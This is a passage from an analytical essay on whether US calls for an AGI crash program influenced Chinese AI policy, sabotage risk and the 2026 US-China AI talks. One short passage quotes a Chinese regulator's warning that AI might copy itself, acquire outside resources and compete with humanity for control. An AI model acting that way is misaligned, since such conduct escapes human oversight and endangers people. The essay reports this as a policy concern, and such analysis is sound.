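| Foreign ministry, September 2026 | No, but it answered calls to slow down | Not in press accounts |

Both statements that cite the call are newspaper articles from the six weeks after the commission's report. This suggests that the call was in the news only briefly, while complaints about controls continued. It doesn't show that the controls influenced Chinese policy more, because officials may complain most about what they hope Washington will change. They could negotiate for chips, but had nothing to gain by protesting against a program that didn't exist.

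### What scholars said about superintelligence

Some Chinese scholars have criticized a race to superintelligence more directly than officials have. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's main newspaper, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned against letting AI development become an arms race. He doubted that current training methods, in which people rate an AI system's answers, would keep a superintelligence in line with human wishes. He thought a country might build the first superintelligence alone but could not make it safe for everyone without international cooperation. He wanted an effective international body to coordinate safety, and preferred slightly slower development to haste that could ruin humanity.

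His interviewer, Peng Fei, said that some developed countries had pressed the accelerator to the floor in their research on superintelligence. Peng was probably thinking mainly of the United States, but did not name it or mention a government program. The editor's note to the English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), refers to technology giants and research institutes around the world racing towards AGI. That version appeared in February, less than three months after Trump's Genesis Mission order. The editors may have had the president's comparison to the Manhattan Project in mind, but their wording more obviously refers to companies.

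Zeng's advice to slow down was much like the American appeals that the foreign ministry dismissed seven months later. Party editors evidently did not object to the idea from a Chinese scientist who placed special responsibility on the countries with the most advanced technology. They had more reason to object when an American executive combined it with a defense of chip controls.

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has taken part in talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since 2019. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) collects its scholars' views. In the Chinese edition, Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, argued that treating technology too much as a security matter only deepens distrust. If governments interpret every advance in AI as a win for one side, she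 wrote, safety cooperation will become politically impossible just when they need it most. She thought that treating China purely as a strategic rival might help American politicians agree with each other but would leave less room to deal with shared dangers.

This is close to the American critics' argument against a crash program, although Xiao applied it to rivalry in general. She proposed more talks between experts, better communication after serious AI incidents, joint discussion of safety testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI. Part of her center's job is to talk to Americans, and its report also appeared in English, so the people who wrote it are probably more hopeful about cooperation than the officials who plan China's defenses. Their views suggest that some Chinese experts support mutual restraint, as a trust dilemma would require, but are little evidence of how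 many leaders agree.

Xiao also wrote that in a crisis, uncertainty about whether an event was a deliberate attack could itself be destabilizing. This bears on MAIM's threats of sabotage, because Hendrycks and Khoja had counted sabotage's ability to work even if the victim never learned who was responsible as an advantage. By Xiao's reasoning, a government whose data center failed at a tense moment might blame its rival for an accident and retaliate. Her proposal for better communication after incidents would reduce that risk, but a saboteur who wanted to stay hidden would have to lie in those communications.

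Chinese expectations about the pace of AI progress also matter for MAIM. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, more and more Chinese scientists see self-improvement as a promising way to reach AGI, but they generally don't expect the rapid, software-driven intelligence explosion that many people in Silicon Valley do. Advisers who expect slower progress would see less danger in an American lead of a few months, and less reason to sabotage an American project.

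Chinese regulators do take a sudden leap in AI seriously, though. In the 2025 edition of its AI safety framework, quoted by Mint, the internet regulator warned that AI might unexpectedly become much more intelligent, copy itself, acquire outside resources and compete with humanity for control. The quoted passage is about AI escaping control and does not mention the United States gaining power over China. For someone who accepts the warning, an American crash program would be dangerous even if the Americans meant well. Engineers at leading Chinese laboratories seem less worried. Some told the Wall Street Journal that a threat to humanity was no more than a distant concern because the technology was too immature. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, suggested that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their systems are more advanced.

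### What the public record leaves out

None of these official statements links a Chinese decision to an American call for a crash program. The CCID author's advice comes closest. It came from a state institute but appeared as one person's opinion in an English-language newspaper aimed largely at foreigners.

Chinese officials had a reason to mention the published American plan to race for AGI. Beijing likes to present itself as the responsible power in AI and the United States as the one that seeks domination. The plan suited that message well, and state newspapers had already used it once. If the leadership had considered the plan important, Xi or Chen could easily have cited it. Their apparent silence suggests that they gave it little thought, or that they saw no point in reviving a proposal that Congress had ignored. They may also have preferred not to tell their own public that Americans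 considered AGI worth a Manhattan Project while China was still trying to catch up.

The conventions of Chinese political writing would hide foreign influence even if it existed. In May 2026 the party's leading journal, *Qiushi*, published Yu Xiaohui's *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (2026), an article on competition in AI. Yu, who heads a state research academy for information technology, begins with Xi's instructions and the two Politburo study sessions on AI that Xi had chaired. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a survey that *Qiushi* produced with CCID, begins with a worldwide technological revolution and China's arrival in the first tier of AI powers. Even an official convinced of AGI's importance by the commission's report would find it wiser to quote Xi when requesting money.

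American ideas also reach Chinese officials through people who choose what to translate. CISS staff circulate a Chinese digest of foreign writing, and the issue for 21 and 22 November 2024 came out just after the commission's report. The first item in that issue, CISS (2024), summarizes an article that an American law professor had published a week earlier about President Biden's national security memorandum on AI. He warned that the memorandum put military uses first and could worsen a technological arms race. The second item is about Ukraine's military AI.

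So at least some Chinese strategists were reading translated American warnings about an AI arms race that week, and those warnings concerned an actual presidential policy. Such summaries may shape Chinese views of the United States more than the original documents do. They also give American critics of a crash program Chinese readers. A critic who argues in public that the commission's call will look hostile in Beijing may help a Chinese analyst see it that way.

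The private discussions among Chinese leaders that would settle the question are not public. Podvig could compare what Soviet leaders said about Reagan's missile shield with what they did only because an adviser's papers became available. The Soviets had protested loudly but at first done little. Chinese leaders could instead be saying almost nothing in public about an American crash program while preparing for one in private.

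## Whether China changed course afterwards

In the two years after the commission's report, the Chinese government put more money into AI and promoted its use in more of the economy. But there is no public sign that it set out to reach AGI before the United States, or that the people who ran its programs had the American recommendation in mind. A crash program to build AGI would need chips, electricity and thousands of engineers, and China would struggle to hide all of that even if its leaders never spoke about it.

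Four tests help distinguish a Chinese counterpart to an AGI Manhattan Project from ordinary industrial policy: whether it aims at AGI, whether the state leads it, whether it moves faster than China's earlier plans, and whether the people behind it cite an American call for such a project as a reason. Failing the last test is the weakest evidence against a match, because Chinese officials usually credit Xi's instructions for a policy, whatever prompted it.

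### Two years of Chinese policy

China's first notable action after the commission's report came two weeks later. On 3 December 2024, its commerce ministry banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and weapons. The Biden administration had tightened its chip controls the day before, which explains the ban much better than the report does.

In January 2025, a few days before DeepSeek released the model that shook American markets, state-backed investors registered a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The fund was therefore not a response to DeepSeek's success. The government embraced the company afterwards, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, joined Xi's meeting with business leaders in February. In March, the head of China's planning agency announced a state venture capital fund that he expected to attract nearly 1 trillion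 yuan. It would run for 20 years and also cover fields such as quantum technology and hydrogen energy, which fits long-term industrial policy better than a rush to build AGI.

Xi told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China should become self-reliant in AI and concentrate on applications. That August, the State Council published its "AI Plus" policy, expanding an initiative from the year before. Its main targets called for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China Daily reports that the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 stresses fully implementing AI Plus, including using AI to process scientific data and make research more efficient.

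Some Chinese companies do want AGI. Liang's hedge fund announced an AGI laboratory in April 2023, which became DeepSeek. DeepSeek now hopes to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in developing AGI, according to Semafor, and its competitor Zhipu plans to spend the proceeds of a domestic share listing on the same goal. In February 2025, Alibaba said that AGI was its main objective and promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous decade.

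Although these companies are private, Chinese state support for those with AGI ambitions would be the closest equivalent to the program the commission proposed, because the commission also wanted the American government to pay companies rather than build its own laboratory. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated Chinese AI models for seven months in 2026, and their chairmen wrote that leading Chinese developers were running heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing.

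But the chairmen thought that Beijing wanted market share and foreign dependence on Chinese technology. They cited a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also cited researchers at a state academy, who had described the approach as combining cheap exports with an ecosystem that customers would find hard to leave. Both committees are hostile to the Chinese government and had good reason to highlight a state race to AGI if they saw one. Their foreword instead describes America as racing to build "Super Intelligence" and China as copying American models to close the gap. Some of these developers also had state support before the commission's report. Zhipu, for example, already had state investors.

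China's effort to make its own chips is clearly a national program, and Chinese officials do link it to American actions, specifically export controls. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who in November 2026 called the latest controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said China would do what was necessary to protect its interests.

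China kept trying to build its own chip industry when Washington relaxed the export controls. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* describes the outcry among China hawks when Trump announced in December 2025 that he would license Nvidia's H200 chip for sale to China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on a "paucity of orders" for the H200 from Chinese companies as China pursued its own chips. Bessent thought China's industry was probably many years behind. Nvidia had by then stopped shipping the licensed chips.

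This is some of the best evidence against a Chinese crash program. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would presumably buy every good chip it could while it developed its own. If Beijing discouraged the purchases, it was putting independence ahead of speed. But other explanations are possible. The American license terms may have deterred buyers, and Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in other countries. The Commerce Department moved to restrict those rentals in November 2026, evidently because it thought they mattered.

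The table applies the four tests to each candidate.

| Candidate | Aims at AGI? | State-led? | Faster than earlier plans? | Do its authors cite an American call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State investment funds, 2025 | No, AI and other industries | Yes | More money | No known case |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | No, mainly adoption | Yes | Yes, with new targets | No known case |
| Five-year plan, 2026–30 | Mainly adoption | Yes | Continues AI Plus | No known case |
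| Domestic chips | Only indirectly | Yes | Probably | No, they cite export controls |
| DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba | Yes | No, though some have state support | Yes | No known case |
| Supercomputing agent, December 2025 | No, scientific research | Yes | Unclear | No known case |

None of them passes all four. The companies aim at AGI without state leadership, and the state programs aim mostly at something else.

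### The supercomputing agent

The last candidate in the table has the most suggestive timing. China's national supercomputing network unveiled in Tianjin an AI agent for scientific research on 23 December 2025, 29 days after Trump ordered the Genesis Mission. The headline of The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026), reprinted from the South China Morning Post, presents the agent as China's way "to take on" Trump's mission.

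The Chinese agent does much the same work that the platform Trump ordered is meant to do. A researcher can describe a problem in ordinary language, and the agent breaks it into steps, finds computing power, runs the simulations, analyzes the results and writes a report. It supports nearly 100 common scientific tasks in fields such as materials science and biotechnology, and it draws on a network that links more than 30 supercomputing centers and serves over 1,000 institutions. The network's operators claim that the agent reduces a day's work to about an hour.

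The network itself is older than any of the American calls. Its organizers started it in 2023 and formally opened it in Tianjin in April 2024, two months before Aschenbrenner published his essay and seven before the commission reported. The date work on the agent began is not public, but 29 days would have been very little time to build it. Trump's order gave the Department of Energy 270 days to show that a comparable American platform worked. The Chinese organizers could have launched an almost finished product sooner, or publicized it more widely, because of the Genesis Mission, but they probably didn't conceive it for that reason.

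They also had an instruction from their own government. Four months earlier, its AI Plus policy had explicitly called for using AI to speed up scientific discovery. The South China Morning Post's headline presents the Chinese system as a response to the Genesis Mission, but the article itself describes the Genesis Mission as "Washington's answer" to AI Plus.

The people responsible for the agent explained it without mentioning the United States, at least in the official account. Qian Depei, who heads the network's expert panel, said in Xinhua's launch report, carried in China Daily as *China launches scientific-computing agent for supercomputing network* (2025), that science was moving from computation toward AI and that agents could bring together scattered computing power, tools and knowledge. The report does not mention Genesis, the commission or a race. The comparison came from journalists.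 Mondo, a news site in Montenegro, repeated the South China Morning Post's comparison and concluded that China was simply moving faster.

Another Chinese research system shows that such comparisons can mislead. The Chinese Academy of Sciences presented an AI system for scientists in April 2026, five months after Trump's order. But the academy had built it on a scientific model released in July 2025, before the Genesis Mission existed. Chinese scholars did pay attention to the mission once Trump announced it, and Fudan University's *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (2026) interpreted it as a national mobilization.

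Even if the Genesis Mission influenced the December launch, this would be weak evidence that calls for an AGI Manhattan Project intensify the race. China would have been reacting to a program that Trump had ordered federal agencies to carry out, rather than to a call for one. It would also have been competing over scientific research, and an agent that runs chemistry simulations is far from AGI.

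### Why the dates cannot settle it

Both governments were so active in these two years that almost any Chinese step followed several American ones:

| Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2024 | Commission's call; tighter chip controls | Ban on mineral exports |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | More chip rules; Stargate | National AI fund; DeepSeek's new model; venture capital fund |
| April 2025 | New limits on Nvidia's H20 chip | Politburo session on self-reliance |
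| Jul–Aug 2025 | AI Action Plan | Academy of Sciences' science model; AI Plus |
| Nov–Dec 2025 | Genesis Mission; H200 licenses | Supercomputing agent |
| Mar–Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Five-year plan; Academy of Sciences' research system |
| November 2026 | Limits on chips in overseas data centers | Threat of countermeasures |

A Chinese AI launch could easily follow an American announcement by coincidence. If Washington made six major AI announcements a year on random dates, a Chinese launch on any given day would have about a 40% chance of falling within 30 days after one of them, even if the two governments ignored each other.

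The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. Among other things, it recommended investing in AI for science. China's AI Plus policy came out about a month later, which is roughly the gap between the Genesis Mission and the Chinese agent. Beijing had been promoting its AI+ Initiative since 2024, and ministries do not usually write a national policy in a month, so the plan is unlikely to have prompted AI Plus, though it could well have led Chinese officials to hurry. If Chinese policy did harden in late 2025, the action plan is a more likely cause than the commission's recommendation, because it came from the president's own administration and so should have alarmed Beijing more.

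The kind of action China took is better evidence of the cause than its timing, because the possible causes should produce different responses. Export controls give a government reason to make its own chips. Successful American models give companies reason to build similar ones, and slow growth gives ministries reason to put AI into factories and public services. Fear that the United States would gain a permanent advantage from AGI should lead to a state program to build AGI first. China has visibly done the first three things, but it has not visibly started a state program to reach AGI first.

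China responded particularly directly to American models. Beijing pressed Chinese companies to match Anthropic's Mythos. By September 2026, according to the House chairmen, an American developer had found that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Chinese officials and engineers could see what Mythos did and set out to reproduce it, whereas the commission had described a capability nobody had.

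This comparison can't rule out a smaller effect. Better chips and stronger models would also help China build AGI, and an official who had read the commission's report might have supported both more strongly. Soviet leaders took more than two years to approve a large response to Reagan's missile shield, so a large Chinese response could still come. So far, no clear example supports the critics' prediction of a matching program.

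Chip controls have a much clearer record of provoking responses. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, a rule that the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 would require data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get an American license before giving certain foreign customers access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures within days. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports was about to expire, which gave Beijing an obvious way to carry out the threat. Chinese officials named the American rule, objected to it and said they would respond, whereas nothing comparable followed the call for an AGI program.

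### Spying and copying, but no known sabotage

Critics also warned that a crash program would invite preventive sabotage. As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have publicly attributed sabotage of an American AI project to China. American officials and researchers have accused China of many other things that are easy to confuse with sabotage.

Many of the allegations against China concern espionage. Harris and Harris wrote that American laboratories were vulnerable to both spying and sabotage, but their claim that China had penetrated the laboratories is about access and stolen secrets. In autumn 2026 American investigators were examining whether a woman who had been close to Nvidia's former chief executive worked with a Chinese spy agency and helped smuggle chips. Reuters had not confirmed that she was a spy, according to its report carried in Chinese by 聯合新聞網, *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範*.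 Even if the allegations are true, smuggling American chips would help China's own AI projects without disabling an American one.

Other accusations are about copying. In spring 2026, the White House complained of "industrial-scale" efforts by Chinese entities to steal American technology, according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. The House chairmen wrote that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models. A developer can train its own model on such answers until it behaves much like the original, and the original's owner may not notice for months.

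Copying may make sabotage less attractive. A Chinese company that learns from American models benefits when those models improve, and would lose that benefit if someone disabled the laboratory that makes them. That changes if Beijing concludes that an American laboratory is about to gain a decisive lead, because copying would then come too late.

China has also obstructed American companies openly. It blocked Meta's purchase of an AI agent company with Chinese founders, and its controls on minerals can slow American chip production. Unlike sabotage, both measures are legal and public, and Beijing can reverse them in a negotiation. The House chairmen also describe an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in September and October 2026 with a hacking tool developed in China and a DeepSeek model. The attack shows that criminals or spies can use Chinese AI, but the tool's origin doesn't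 identify the attacker, and the targets were banks, not AI companies.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no sabotage happened. A covert operation might look like an equipment failure, and a company that discovered one might keep quiet to protect its share price. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that China had sabotaged an American AI project, and a 30% chance that the public would have heard about it if so. Hearing nothing should lower the 10% only to about 7%. But American officials have readily accused China of theft, so they would probably publicize sabotage too, unless doing so exposed their sources.

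The record also doesn't test Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which predicts sabotage when a rival approaches a strategic monopoly. The American government started no AGI crash program, and American companies' models had not given the United States control over China. Under those conditions, someone who accepts MAIM would expect little sabotage, and so would someone who thinks China would never dare attempt it.

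### The talks of 2026

In 2026 the two governments began to discuss the dangers of AI while competing over it. Such talks would be unexpected in a simple spiral, where each alarming step leads to another and leaves little room for agreement. The governments had already made one small agreement on 16 November 2024, three days before the commission published its recommendation, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

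Trump and Xi agreed to start a formal dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and Guo confirmed the decision on 19 May. Bessent said the two countries particularly wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Relations did not noticeably improve. A month later, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) complained that, despite the agreement, American institutions, companies and politicians were smearing Chinese AI and putting up barriers to cooperation.

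The first round of talks took place just before Xi's visit to Washington in September. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) reported that the Americans had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. She also noted that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. China therefore had a reason to sound cooperative even if it cared little about the dialogue.

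After the summit, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and another round of talks by November, but they used different terms for the subject. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying that China "respects the US side's wording", but the ministry kept writing "artificial intelligence". On 29 September a Chinese spokesperson said that Beijing was willing to continue the exchanges, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

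Trump made clear that he did not see the agreement as a reason to slow down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year. He did not want to open American AI to the Chinese because, he said, countries in the lead don't do that.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. That day Trump told other leaders there that he opposed any "robust regulation" of AI. The next day he told reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

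China's account was more cautious. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The Chinese embassy in Washington used nearly the same words when reporters asked about Trump's claim. Neither statement mentioned guardrails. Xi could have meant a binding limit on advanced models or another round of meetings, and Beijing did not say which.

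Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. Without a text, the two militaries could easily disagree about what counts as a major operation or how involved humans must be.

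Still, these agreements are hard to reconcile with the idea that each government treats every move by the other as proof of hostility. Both wanted a way to talk after an accident, and the incident channel they set up reduced the danger Xiao Qian had described, that a government would mistake a failure for an attack. This cooperation fits a trust dilemma better than a prisoner's dilemma, though two governments determined to race would also want to avoid a war by mistake. The Soviet Union, for example, went on to build more than 1,000 ICBMs after it set up a hotline with Washington in 1963.
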